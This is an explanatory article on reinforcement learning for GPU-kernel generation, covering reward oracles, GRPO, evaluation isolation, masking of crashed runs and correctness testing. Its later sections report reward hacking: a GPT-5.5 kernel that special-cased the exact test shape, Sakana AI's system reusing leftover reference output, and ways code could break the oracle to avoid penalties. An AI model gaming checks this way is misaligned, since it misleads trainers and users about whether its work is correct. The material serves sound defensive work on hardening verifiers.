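# Training models to write GPU kernels with compile-and-test rewards: how the reward shapes what they learn

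## GPU kernels and reinforcement learning from checked results

A GPU kernel is a small compiled program that runs in parallel on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most of the arithmetic in machine learning. Matrix multiplications, normalizations and activation functions all run as kernels, and few programmers can write fast ones. Since 2025 several research groups have used reinforcement learning to train language models to write them. The model makes many attempts at a task, receives a number (the reward) for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. For kernels, the reward can be computed automatically by compiling the code, comparing its output with that of a trusted implementation, and timing it. What the model learns depends on how its trainers convert these results into a reward.

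METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, roughly estimates in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) that optimized kernels save hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more. Good kernels can also take years to appear. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was five years old before FlashAttention, a fast kernel for its central operation, appeared. A version of FlashAttention for NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs came two years after those chips were released.

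### One operation, many kernels

An application starts on the CPU, which launches kernels on the GPU. As NVIDIA's *Programming Model* explains, a launch starts many threads, often millions, which all execute the same code on different data. Threads are grouped into blocks, and each block runs on one of the GPU's streaming multiprocessors. The blocks may run in any order, so one block cannot depend on another's results. Each multiprocessor has its own small, very fast memory, and all of them can access a large but slower "global" memory.

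The programmer has to decide which thread computes what, and when data moves between slow and fast memory. These decisions greatly affect the speed but don't change the mathematical result. Simon Boehm's *How to Optimize a CUDA Matmul Kernel for cuBLAS-like Performance* (2022) starts with a plain matrix multiplication that reaches 1.3% of the speed of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library. Making neighbouring threads read neighbouring addresses raises this to 8.5%. Keeping pieces of the matrices in fast memory raises it to 12.8%, and making each thread compute a small square of the output raises it to 68.7%. The last version in the accompanying code, *SGEMM CUDA*, reaches 93.7%, about seventy times the speed of the first.

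Much of this work does not carry over to the next chip. In *Outperforming cuBLAS on H100*, the blogger cudaforfun adapted Boehm's method to a newer NVIDIA GPU and reached 32 trillion operations per second, against 716 trillion for cuBLAS. The comparison is unfair, as cudaforfun concedes, because Boehm's design does not use tensor cores, the units that multiply small matrices in a single instruction. A rewrite around tensor cores reached 317 trillion, and further changes made the kernel 7% faster than cuBLAS.

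Other gains come from reorganizing the computation. *KernelBench*, a blog post by Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which created the benchmark of the same name, shows a kernel by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that fuses a matrix multiplication, a division, a sum and a scaling into one operation. It runs about three times as fast as PyTorch, the standard machine-learning library, because it avoids writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back. In another task, PyTorch builds a full matrix from a diagonal and multiplies by it, which only scales each row. Several models wrote kernels that scale the rows directly, and these ran more than twelve times as fast.

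### CUDA and Triton

CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for GPU programming, and AMD's counterpart, HIP, is similar. In a typical CUDA kernel, the programmer writes the instructions for a single thread. To add two vectors, each thread computes its index from its block number and its position in the block, checks that the index falls inside the vector, and adds one pair of numbers.

Triton is a Python-like language in which the programmer writes instructions for a whole block of data at once. The heart of a vector addition, condensed from the tutorial Triton's *Vector Addition*, takes five lines:

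```
i = tl.program_id(0) * BLOCK + tl.arange(0, BLOCK)
inside = i < n
x = tl.load(x_ptr + i, mask=inside)
y = tl.load(y_ptr + i, mask=inside)
tl.store(out_ptr + i, x + y, mask=inside)
```

Each copy of the program uses its index to work out which positions in the vectors it handles, and a mask marks which of those positions exist. The copy loads the numbers at those positions from both vectors, adds them, and writes the sums to the output. The tutorial adds vectors of 98,432 numbers in blocks of 1,024, which takes 97 copies. The last copy has only 128 numbers to add, and the mask keeps it from reading or writing the 896 positions beyond the end. It is easy to forget the mask, and a test on a vector whose length is an exact multiple of 1,024 would miss the bug.

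According to OpenAI's *Introducing Triton* (2021), the Triton compiler handles three jobs that CUDA leaves to the programmer: grouping memory accesses into large transfers, managing the fast shared memory, and scheduling work within a multiprocessor. In both languages, the programmer still divides the work between multiprocessors. This difference has since narrowed, because CUDA now also offers a programming style in which, according to NVIDIA, the programmer works with blocks of data called tiles and the compiler assigns the threads. A model trained to write Triton has fewer low-level details to get wrong than one trained to write CUDA, but less control over them.

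### A KernelBench task

Most work on training models to write kernels uses KernelBench or tasks built like it. Each task gives the model a short PyTorch program, called the reference, in which a class named `Model` performs some computation. Two helper functions produce the inputs and set their size and number format. The model must reply with a class named `ModelNew` that takes the same inputs and returns the same outputs using custom kernels. It can choose which operations to replace and how.

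The 250 tasks come in three levels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication or a convolution. These are hard to speed up because PyTorch already calls expert-written kernels for them. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, such as a convolution followed by a bias and an activation, where fusion can help. Level 3 has 50 complete architectures, including AlexNet and a small GPT.

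To grade a reply, the benchmark runs both classes on five sets of random inputs and compares the outputs, then times both over repeated trials. Ouyang and colleagues combine the two findings in a measure called fast_p, the share of tasks with a correct kernel that runs more than p times as fast as the reference:

fast_p = (1/N) × (number of tasks where the kernel is correct and speedup > p)

Here N is the number of tasks and speedup is the reference's time divided by the kernel's time. Suppose a model fails one of four tasks and solves the others at 0.8, 1.5 and 3 times the reference's speed. Then fast_0, which measures only correctness, is 75%, fast_1 is 50% and fast_2 is 25%. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that thresholds below 1 are useful in training, since reaching even a fraction of PyTorch's speed is an achievement for a new kernel.

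In their own tests in early 2025, DeepSeek R1 had the best fast_1 on Level 2, at 36%, and GPT-4o scored 5%. By May 2026 the strongest models routinely wrote correct kernels but did not routinely beat PyTorch. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.5 five attempts per task, and the model wrote a correct kernel for 99% of Level 1 tasks and a faster one for 52%. These results are not directly comparable with the 2025 figures, because the earlier models had one attempt each and Zhang and colleagues used different GPUs, extra correctness tests and a faster PyTorch baseline.

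The current official version of KernelBench is v0.1, and copies of the project's documentation from the first half of 2026, in Ecosyste.ms' *KernelBench* entry, list nothing newer. KernelBench-Verified is a separate, stricter extension by researchers at Meta and Stanford. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* explains that dozens of the original Level 1 and 2 tasks finished in microseconds on an H100, so the fixed time needed to launch a kernel could hide differences in kernel quality. The new version resizes the tasks to take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. The ReLU activation function, for example, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. The update also repairs tasks whose output barely depended on the input and adds an optional wider range of random test inputs. Speedups measured on the original release are therefore not directly comparable with those measured on v0.1, and papers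 do not always say which version they used.

### Rewards from checks instead of preferences

Reinforcement learning for language models first became widespread as a way to fit them to human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and its prediction serves as the reward. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara et al., 2026) contrasts this with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where fixed rules compute the reward from facts that a program can check. These include whether a mathematics answer matches the known solution, whether a kernel compiles, and whether the kernel's output agrees with the reference.

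Such rewards are cheaper than human judgments and do not inherit a rater's biases. Tehrani and colleagues also call them deterministic, but that is less accurate for speed, because timings vary from run to run. JAX's *Writing high-performance matrix multiplication kernels for Blackwell* also warns readers not to believe matrix-multiplication benchmarks that leave out how the input numbers were distributed. A model can also exploit checkable rewards by learning a shortcut that satisfies the checks without doing the work.

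The reward oracle is the procedure that compiles, runs, tests and times a kernel and reports the results. The reward function is the formula that turns this report into one number. Papers often describe the two together, but *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella et al., 2025) separates them clearly. Its oracle first checks that the reply has the right format and contains no known shortcut. It then checks for compilation errors, runtime errors and wrong outputs, and times the kernel only if it is correct. The reward function then gives an incorrect kernel a score of 0 and a correct one 0.3 plus its speedup.

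Other trainers put quite different prices on the same findings. Take a correct kernel that exactly matches the speed of its baseline:

- Baronio and colleagues pay 1.3, and would pay 10.3 if the kernel were ten times as fast.
- Tehrani and colleagues pass the score through an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1. The kernel earns 0.55, a doubling of its speed raises that to 0.77, and beyond about five times the baseline's speed there is almost nothing left to gain.
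- *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026), on kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips, pays 0.90 and sets a ceiling of 1.30.
- *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) pays 1.0, and adds or subtracts according to the logarithm of the speedup. It also pays 0.1 for a kernel that compiles and then fails the tests, which earns nothing from Baronio or Tehrani and their colleagues.

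The oracles differ as well. Baronio and colleagues time kernels against PyTorch running one operation after another, while Tehrani and colleagues time them against the output of PyTorch's compiler, so "twice as fast" means something different in each case, even before a formula converts it into a reward. Trainers can use the distinction between oracle and formula to diagnose a model's failures. If wrong kernels pass, the oracle needs repair, but if the oracle's results are correct and the model still writes safe, slow kernels, the formula is the more likely cause.

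### One step of GRPO

Most of these projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it to update the model from the reward. A single step goes as follows.

The model first writes several complete attempts, called rollouts, at the same task. Baronio and colleagues sample 16. Together they form a group. The oracle examines each one and the reward function gives it a score r. GRPO then computes each rollout's advantage A, which measures how far it landed above or below its own group:

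A = (r − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Suppose two kernels in a group of eight pass and earn a reward of 1, and the other six fail and earn 0. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each passing kernel gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each failing one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

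Finally the update makes the tokens (the word fragments that the model writes) of the two passing rollouts more probable and those of the six failing rollouts less probable. All tokens in a rollout carry the same advantage, so a brilliant line in a kernel that fails for want of a semicolon is pushed down along with the mistake. To keep any one step small, GRPO looks at the ratio ρ between a token's probability under the updated model and its probability when the model wrote it, and maximizes the average over all tokens of

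min( ρ × A, clip(ρ) × A )

where clip(ρ) holds the ratio within set limits. Baronio and colleagues use 0.8 and 1.28. Once a token in a good rollout has become 28% more probable, the formula offers no further gain for raising it. The full formula also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a fixed copy of the model, which Baronio and colleagues switch off by giving it a weight of zero.

Because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, they depend on the relative spacing of scores within a group and not on the overall size of the reward. If a pass scored 10 instead of 1, every advantage in the example would stay the same. Rare successes also count for more. If only one kernel in eight passes, its advantage rises to about +2.65. If all eight fail and score 0, there are no differences to learn from.

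If one of the two correct kernels in the same group matches the reference's speed and the other runs at half of it, Baronio and colleagues' formula gives them scores of 1.3 and 0.8, and their advantages are about +2.20 and +1.14. A pass-or-fail reward would push the model equally towards both kernels, but this formula pushes it nearly twice as hard towards the faster one, even though the oracle tested the same code in both cases.

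### Kernels as a training ground

Kernels suit this method well because nobody has to grade them by hand and the model can keep learning after it first writes a correct one. An ordinary programming exercise ends once the code passes its unit tests, but a correct kernel can nearly always be made a bit faster, and Baronio and colleagues stress that speedup is a continuous goal. Early results were good, with Tehrani and colleagues raising the share of tasks that GPT-5 solves correctly on a single attempt from 43.7% to 77.0%.

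The first difficulty is that models have seen little kernel code. Estimates of CUDA's share of The Stack, a large collection of public code, range from 0.073% (Ouyang and colleagues, for v1.2) to less than 0.01% (Baronio and colleagues). Tehrani and colleagues count 96 million Python samples in a later version of the collection, against 18,162 examples in KernelBook, a dataset that pairs PyTorch programs with Triton code. That Triton code was generated by a compiler, and they argue that a model trained to imitate it will learn the compiler's patterns and is unlikely to outperform it.

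Training examples are even scarcer for AMD's chips, because most data and tools assume NVIDIA hardware. In *AMDKernelVault*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had language models generate kernels and kept those that passed tests on AMD GPUs, which yielded 62,153 samples in HIP and 39,893 in Triton. This eases the shortage, but the same kind of automatic test selects the examples and later supplies the reward.

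The second difficulty is that those tests cover a finite number of inputs. KernelBench tests each kernel on five random inputs of one fixed size, a number Scaling Intelligence Lab chose to keep evaluation fast. Passing all five is decent evidence that a kernel is correct if it was written by someone trying to compute the right thing, but weaker evidence if it came from a model that has had thousands of attempts to discover what the five inputs have in common.

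## Turning generated code into a verdict

The reward oracle works in stages and stops at the first one the model's reply fails, so a reply without code never occupies a GPU. *MusaCoder* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes MooreEval, the oracle that the chip maker Moore Threads uses to train its kernel-writing models. For each reply, MooreEval records whether the code compiled, produced correct output and obeyed the task's rules, along with its speedup, an error category and the details of any error. The reward function needs only some of these fields, but the others help the trainers see where kernels are failing.

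### The six stages

The oracle first extracts the code and, in KernelBench-style tasks, checks that it defines a `ModelNew` class with the right interface. Detecting a failure here takes almost no compute, although the model has already spent time writing the reply. The cause may be a formatting slip, or the model may never have reached an answer. *Recursive AI-Led Development of Frontier Industrial Coding Model* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second case from the training of iCoder-27B, a model for GPU kernels and hardware design. One KernelBench task needed a sum over the whole input before a division, and the model tried to make all blocks wait for each other inside one Triton kernel, which Triton does not allow. It restated this dead end 971 times and never wrote a kernel. After reinforcement learning, it launched a second kernel for the division.

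The oracle next inspects the source without running it. This also takes little compute, and it catches forbidden library calls and known shortcuts. A hit can mean that the model is avoiding the work, or only that it has misunderstood which PyTorch operations the task lets it keep. Inspection cannot show everything the code will do, so MooreEval also records which PyTorch operations run.

Compilation catches syntax errors, wrong types, missing headers and failed links. These errors suggest that the model doesn't yet know the language or its libraries well, but they are weak evidence about whether its algorithm was right. Compiling CUDA requires only a CPU, so Cheng and colleagues compile on one set of machines and execute on another, and a failed build uses no GPU time. *CUDA Agent* (2026) describes a similar split, with compilation in a CPU sandbox and a separate pool of 128 NVIDIA H20 GPUs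 for testing and timing. Separating the stages helps less with Triton, which normally compiles a kernel when the program first launches it, so many compilation errors appear only once a GPU is in use.

Most failures come after compilation. Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B, the model they trained iCoder from, on KernelBench's 100 Level 2 tasks. Of its programs, 89 compiled, but only 28 were correct, and only 17 were both correct and more than 5% faster than the reference. For iCoder, the figures were 97, 74 and 40.

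A kernel may read or write outside its arrays, run out of memory or never finish when the oracle runs it. An illegal memory access usually comes from an indexing mistake, such as a forgotten mask. A hang takes up the most GPU time of these failures, because the kernel holds the GPU until the time limit expires.

If the kernel finishes, the oracle checks that its output has the same shape and number format as the reference's and that the values match within a set tolerance. A wrong shape suggests the model misread the operation or lost track of the tensor's layout. Wrong values in the right shape can come from a mistaken formula, a bad index or too little numerical precision, and a bare "mismatch" result doesn't identify which. MooreEval also reports the share of random tests the kernel passed, which can distinguish a kernel that is wrong everywhere from one that fails only on particular inputs.

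Timing comes last and covers only correct kernels, because a wrong kernel can look fast by skipping part of the computation. A correct but slow kernel shows that the model can translate PyTorch into GPU code but has not learned to optimize it. Timing requires repeated runs on the target type of GPU. Tehrani and colleagues queue each request until that GPU is free, then average the runtime over 100 executions.

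### Isolating each evaluation

A process that uses an NVIDIA GPU has a CUDA context, which holds its memory allocations, loaded kernels and error state. An illegal memory access usually leaves this context unusable, so every later GPU call from the same process fails. If an oracle tests sixteen kernels one after another in a single process and the third writes outside its array, the remaining thirteen may all fail, including the correct ones. Training would then push the model away from good code because of a bug in another rollout.

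Sharing a GPU also distorts timing, because programs compete for multiprocessors and memory bandwidth. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, measured the equivalent problem for ordinary CPU programs. When they reran unchanged code on machines that were also handling the training, its speed rank against a fixed set of human solutions moved by 41.2 percentile points on average. They tried to convert these times into the times measured on isolated machines, using 36,660 pairs of measurements, but the fitted formulas predicted worse than guessing the average. They therefore moved execution to a separate cluster. Competition for shared hardware causes the distortion on both CPUs and GPUs, though its size may differ on a GPU.

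Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DR. KERNEL*, built an environment called KernelGYM to deal with both problems. It handles a kernel as follows:

1. The training program sends the kernel to a central server, which keeps a lasting record of every task and every worker.
2. The server assigns the task to a free worker. Each GPU has one worker, which runs one task at a time, so nothing else competes with the kernel while the worker times it.
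3. The worker starts a fresh process to run the kernel. The worker itself never touches CUDA, so a crash destroys only the new process.
4. The new process reports a pass, a mismatch, a runtime error or a compilation error, and times the kernel if it passed.
5. A monitor checks that each worker is still alive. If one dies, the monitor restarts it and gives its unfinished task to a healthy worker.

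The server also puts a task back in the queue if no result arrives in time, and trainers can add or remove GPUs without stopping the run. This isolation adds overhead, because every evaluation has to load its software and create a CUDA context again. Liu and colleagues trained for 300 steps, with 16 attempts per task and up to three turns per attempt. If their batch size of 16 refers to tasks, the run required up to 768 evaluations per step and 230,400 in total.

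Automatic retries need a limit because a kernel with an endless loop will time out on every worker that receives it. MooreEval caps the number of retries and does not retry errors that would recur, such as syntax errors or wrong outputs.

Contamination can also spread through files and settings. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026), shared storage let edits made under one experimental condition appear in the evaluation of another, until the researchers gave each job its own storage. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a general coding model, describes environment variables that leaked into the tests and made them return wrong results.

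### When no verdict arrives

The oracle sometimes breaks before it judges the kernel, for example because the compiler crashes, a GPU fails or a request gets lost. The kernel has then neither passed nor failed, so the accurate result is "could not be judged".

Failures caused by the test environment are common enough to matter. The developers of KAT-Coder audited a sample of early rollouts and found at least one such failure in about 16% of them. They had been tuning the learning algorithm's settings, which could not fix the problem. Chambon and colleagues point out that if each test has a 2% chance of an infrastructure failure and a program must pass 30 tests, 45.5% of correct programs will hit at least one. With KernelBench's five inputs, the same fault rate would still affect nearly 10%.

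An AI agent ran much of iCoder's training, within rules set by Yang and colleagues. One rule required every evaluation to end as pass, fail or unjudged. The agent had to decide which errors counted as unjudged and what the training algorithm should do with them. It found that compiler crashes, simulation timeouts, GPU failures, dropped requests and malformed input files could all prevent a verdict. Scoring these cases as 0 penalized the tasks with the least reliable tools and made a broken tool look like a weakness of the model.

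The resulting procedure compares each error with a closed list of infrastructure failures. Anything not on the list counts as the model's own failure. The system retries a listed failure a limited number of times, and if there is still no verdict it records −1. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the training program can recognize −1 as a marker for missing data. It then calculates GRPO's advantages from the judged rollouts alone:

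N = number of rollouts in the group with a verdict

mean = (sum of their rewards) / N

variance = (sum of their squared distances from the mean) / (N − 1)

A = (r − mean) / (√variance + a tiny constant) for a judged rollout, and A = 0 for an unjudged one

The tiny constant prevents division by zero. If a group has fewer than two judged rollouts, all its advantages are zero. The program divides the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, by the number of judged rollouts, so rollouts without a verdict do not reduce the weight of the others. Excluding rollouts without a verdict in this way is called masking.

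### Two crashes in a group of eight

In an example group of eight rollouts, two kernels pass, four fail and two evaluations crash. A pass earns 1 and a failure 0. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) derives from the GRPO formula that if k of n rollouts pass, each pass has an advantage of √((n − k)/k) and each failure −√(k/(n − k)). This uses the population variance, which divides by n rather than n − 1, as in the previous section's example. Masking the two crashes leaves n = 6 and k = 2, so each pass gets +1.41 and each failure −0.71. The table compares this with three other ways to treat the crashes.

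| Score for each crash | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a real failure | Advantage of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (masked) | +1.41 | −0.71 | 0 |
| 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Mean of the six judged rollouts, 1/3 | +1.63 | −0.82 | 0 |
| −1, treated as a real reward | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |

Scoring the crashes as 0 makes the task look harder than it was. The two passes get 22% too much credit, and the four failures get 18% too small a penalty. The error is worse for the two crashed rollouts, because training pushes the model away from code that nobody has tested. If one of them was correct, the group had three passes out of eight, and that kernel should have received +1.29 instead of −0.58.

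Giving crashed evaluations the group's mean score makes their own advantages zero but inflates those of the other rollouts. The two extra scores at the mean lower the standard deviation from 0.47 to 0.41, which makes the advantages of all six judged rollouts 15% too large, or 18% with the N − 1 formula used for iCoder. The error grows as more evaluations crash. If six crash and leave one pass and one failure, those two get advantages of +2 and −2 instead of +1 and −1.

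The last row shows what would happen if the training program mistakenly treated the marker as a reward. The passes happen to keep the right advantage in this example, but the four real failures get no penalty, and training pushes the crashed rollouts down as hard as it pushes the passes up.

Crashes can also create a learning signal where none should exist. Suppose six kernels pass and two evaluations crash because of faults in the test equipment. Masking the crashes leaves six equal scores, so there is no update. If the crashes score 0 instead, each pass gets +0.58 and each crash gets −1.73, and the whole update comes from those faults.

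Yang and colleagues do not report a training run without masking, so its benefit for iCoder is unknown. The closest evidence comes from *Explore More, Drift Less*, which trained agents to complete tasks in simulated apps by writing code. Its system also removes server-caused crashes before computing the group's mean and standard deviation. Similar runs levelled off at about 47% of tasks solved before the researchers stabilized the servers and added this rule, and reached 73–74% afterwards. The researchers could not separate the effect of fewer false failures from that of fewer lost attempts.

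### Deciding who is to blame

Masking works only if the oracle can distinguish its own faults from the model's. Timeouts are especially ambiguous because a kernel may exceed the time limit due to an infinite loop or an overloaded machine. MooreEval attributes the failure to the kernel if compilation or execution takes too long, and to the infrastructure if a worker dies or the retries run out. *Explore More, Drift Less* likewise gives 0 to an agent that wrote an infinite loop, and removes a rollout only when the server classifies the fault as its own.

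Its authors call this attribution a heuristic and know of no way to make it exact. Blaming the model for a server fault records a failure it didn't cause, while blaming the server for a bad kernel removes a real failure and makes the model look better than it is. If the oracle in the example above wrongly masked two of the four real failures, two passes and two failures would remain, with advantages of +1 and −1. The passes would get too little credit, the two remaining failures would get too large a penalty, and the two masked kernels would get no penalty at all.

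A model could also learn to exploit a rule that masks crashes too readily. Masking does not reward a crash, but it removes the penalty that a wrong kernel would receive. Code that reliably breaks the oracle would then become more common relative to code that is judged and fails. For iCoder, only listed errors reported through a trusted internal channel can produce the unjudged verdict, and nothing the generated code prints can trigger it. The training rules also call for a halt when too many evaluations go unjudged.

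### Failing closed

An oracle fails closed if it gives a pass only when it has evidence for one. The hardware-design tasks in iCoder's training showed why this matters. In these tasks, the model writes a description of a circuit and a test program simulates it. Some of the test programs could stop without reporting a result. The oracle looked for failure messages and, finding none, gave full reward to designs whose tests had never finished.

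After the repair, a design earns 1 only if the test program explicitly reports success. If the program reports nothing, the design earns 0 unless the cause is on the list of infrastructure failures. Where a test counts mismatches between the design and a reference, Yang and colleagues require zero mismatches and at least one comparison, because a test that compares nothing also finds zero mismatches.

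The reverse error also occurred. In one benchmark, the test program tried to open a missing file before it reached the model's design. In another, the simulator was the wrong version and supported different language features. Both faults would have counted against designs that the oracle had not fairly tested, so they now trigger a retry and, if that fails, an unjudged verdict.

The same risk applies to kernel oracles. Generated Python code can end its own process with a success exit code before the comparison begins. An oracle that checks only for error messages or a bad exit code would pass such a kernel. It is safer to pass a kernel only when the oracle's own code reports that it compared every required output and found them all within tolerance.

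## Testing whether the output is correct

A correctness test has to allow some difference between the kernel's output and the reference's, because two correct programs rarely produce identical floating-point numbers. The usual test runs the kernel and the reference on a few random inputs of one fixed shape, and accepts the kernel if every element of its output is within a set tolerance of the reference's. Whether a wrong kernel earns a reward therefore depends on the tolerance and on the values and shape of the inputs.

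### Why the comparison needs a tolerance

A computer rounds after every floating-point operation, so the order of operations affects the result. In 32-bit floating point (fp32), representable numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting before adding 1 gives 1. A GPU kernel splits a long sum among many threads and combines their partial sums, usually in a different order from PyTorch, so the two results differ slightly even if both are correct.

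Rounding errors partly cancel, so the typical error in a sum of N numbers grows with √N. Zhang and colleagues estimate it as ε√N, where ε is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, the gap between 1 and the next fp32 number. For a million numbers this gives 0.00012, and they expect up to 0.0006 after several sums and nonlinear functions in a row.

The standard test accepts an element if

|k − r| ≤ atol + rtol × |r|

where k is the kernel's value, r is the reference's, and atol and rtol are the absolute and relative tolerances. The original KernelBench set both to 0.01. If the reference's value is 2, the allowed difference is 0.01 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.03, so 2.02 passes and 2.05 fails. A single failing element is enough to reject the kernel.

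The absolute tolerance (atol) lets values near zero pass without an exact match, but if all the correct values are much smaller than atol, almost any small numbers pass. *Case Study* (2026), by Wafer, a start-up whose agent writes kernels, describes a kernel that combined a matrix multiplication with a softmax. The softmax turns 16,384 scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so a typical correct value is about 0.00006. Wafer had set both tolerances to 0.001, so a zero would pass in place of such a value. The kernel requested 256 bytes more fast memory than the AMD GPU had, but the runtime software launched it anyway. It returned garbage in 0.020 milliseconds, passed the test and showed a speedup of 104.89 times. Wafer's staff noticed only because the speed was implausible.

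According to the Scaling Intelligence Lab, METR filtered 43 tasks out of KernelBench in 2025, some of them because their outputs lay within the 0.01 tolerance.

### The ReLU kernel that returned its input

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. KernelBench's ReLU task uses a 4,096 by 393,216 matrix of random numbers between 0 and 1 as its test input. None of these numbers is negative, so the correct output equals the input. The prompt includes the code that generates the inputs, which shows their shape and range.

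GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returns its input unchanged if the input has exactly 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, and runs a working ReLU kernel for any other size. The program passed the standard test. Because it did no arithmetic and moved no data there, it showed a 374-fold speedup, the largest that Zhang and colleagues measured. They call the shortcut deliberate because the size check matches the test exactly and the model clearly could write the real kernel. Testing other shapes would not have caught the shortcut, since the program handles those correctly.

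KernelBench-Verified runs each kernel on the original inputs and on three hidden copies, multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1 respectively. The negated copy exposes the ReLU shortcut, because the correct output is zero everywhere and the shortcut's output was off by as much as 1.0. On 35 of the 250 tasks, at least one of the seven models wrote a kernel that passed on the original inputs and failed on a scaled copy.

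Some of these failures were ordinary numerical mistakes. In a normalization kernel, GPT-5.5 computed the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This formula needs only one pass over the data, but when the two terms are nearly equal, their difference can be mostly rounding error. For values around 1,000 with a variance of 0.01, the mean of the squares is close to a million, where fp32 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so the subtraction cannot return 0.01. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs, 0.236 on inputs three times as large and 0.089 on inputs a hundredth of the size.

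Tests that vary the scale and sign of the inputs can still miss bugs. One task computes a loss from a 32,768 by 32,768 matrix of predictions, with one target per column. Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI, wrote a kernel that matched the targets to rows instead. The output is a single average over about a billion elements, and because the predictions and targets are independent random numbers, the mistake barely changes it. The kernel passed on all four input sets with an 8.3-fold speedup, and Zhang and colleagues found the bug only by having two language models review the code. More random inputs of the same kind would not have exposed the bug, because the test needs inputs that link rows to targets, for example by putting larger predictions in each row whose index matches that of a positive target.

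### Other shapes, repeated runs and special values

A test that always uses the same input shape can miss indexing errors, such as a missing mask in the first section's vector addition, no matter how many random values it runs the kernel on.

Running a kernel only once per input misses other errors, which appear on later calls. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KernelAudit*, describe a kernel that gave the right answer on its first call and wrong answers on the second and third, with relative errors of up to 17.8. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* describes a matrix multiplication that returned the same block of memory on every call, so a second call overwrote the first result. Skipping the new allocation also helped it look fast, with a recorded speedup of 4.04.

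Tests that sum only a few numbers may not reveal that a kernel keeps its running total in low precision. A 16-bit floating-point number (fp16) cannot represent 2,049, so a program that adds up ones in fp16 gets stuck at 2,048. A well-written kernel reads fp16 inputs but keeps the total in fp32.

Ordinary random inputs also contain no infinities or NaNs ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation such as 0/0). PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN for NaN, but a CUDA kernel that computes `fmaxf(x, 0)` returns 0, because `fmaxf` ignores a NaN when its other argument is a number.

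### Output left over from the reference

A kernel can pass without writing anything if its output array already contains the right answer. Scaling Intelligence Lab lists this among the common shortcuts on KernelBench. It can happen as follows:

1. The oracle runs the reference, saves a copy of the result and releases the original memory.
2. PyTorch keeps the released block for reuse and does not clear it.
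3. The generated program requests an output array of the same size and receives that block.
4. Its kernel does nothing, and the oracle compares the reference's result with itself.

The best-known case of a memory exploit came from the Japanese company Sakana AI. In February 2025, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that the company's system had matched or beaten PyTorch on 186 of the 250 KernelBench tasks. The median speedup on those tasks was 1.52 times, and a few operations ran at least 50 times faster. They also released more than 17,000 kernels that they described as verified. The system prompted existing language models for kernels instead of training a model, kept those that passed its correctness check, and prompted for improved versions of them. A flaw in the check therefore affected selection much as it would affect a reward.

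Outside analysts could not confirm the speedups, and within days Sakana AI published a correction. The company admitted that its system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had avoided the correctness check in a number of cases, as quoted in the Hackster.io article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). That description fits the leftover-output shortcut. In its September 2025 follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Sakana AI introduced a stricter benchmark called robust-kbench and said that existing benchmarks had exploitable loopholes and tested too few conditions.

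It is easy to stop a kernel from passing by reusing the reference's output left in memory. The test can run the generated kernel before the reference, run the two in separate processes, or fill free memory with NaNs so that an unwritten output fails the comparison. Recent test systems include such protection. For example, the one in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) invalidates any KernelBench solution that reuses the reference's output.

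### Twelve gates and 2,638 accepted kernels

*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, published in August 2026, measures how often these problems occur in kernels that a working system had already accepted. The kernels come from DR. KERNEL's public set of worked examples. Researchers use these examples for supervised training before reinforcement learning, so a model trained on them directly imitates their mistakes.

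The verifier applies twelve requirements, called gates. Two did not apply here, because the kernels compute no gradients and come without the compiler's resource data. One kernel can fail several gates, so the counts overlap. Each percentage covers only the kernels that the gate could test.

| What the kernel must do | Kernels that failed | Share of those tested |
|---|---|---|
| Put NaNs and infinities where the reference does | 868 | 34.2% |
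| Give correct values on varied inputs, including zeros and very large or small numbers | 608 | 23.6% |
| Work at other shapes | 420 | 18.1% |
| Keep an fp32 running total for fp16 inputs | 352 | 13.8% |
| Keep the error of sums within a limit that grows with √N | 351 | 13.7% |
| Work in fp32 and two 16-bit formats | 287 | 11.3% |
| Treat numbers close to zero, below the normal fp32 range, as the reference does | 238 | 9.3% |
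| Sum correctly on an input that exposes a bad order of addition | 136 | 5.3% |
| Give identical bytes on five runs | 126 | 4.9% |
| Leave the output on the same device as the input | 45 | 1.8% |
| Compute correct gradients | not applicable | – |
| Fit the GPU's resource limits | not applicable | – |

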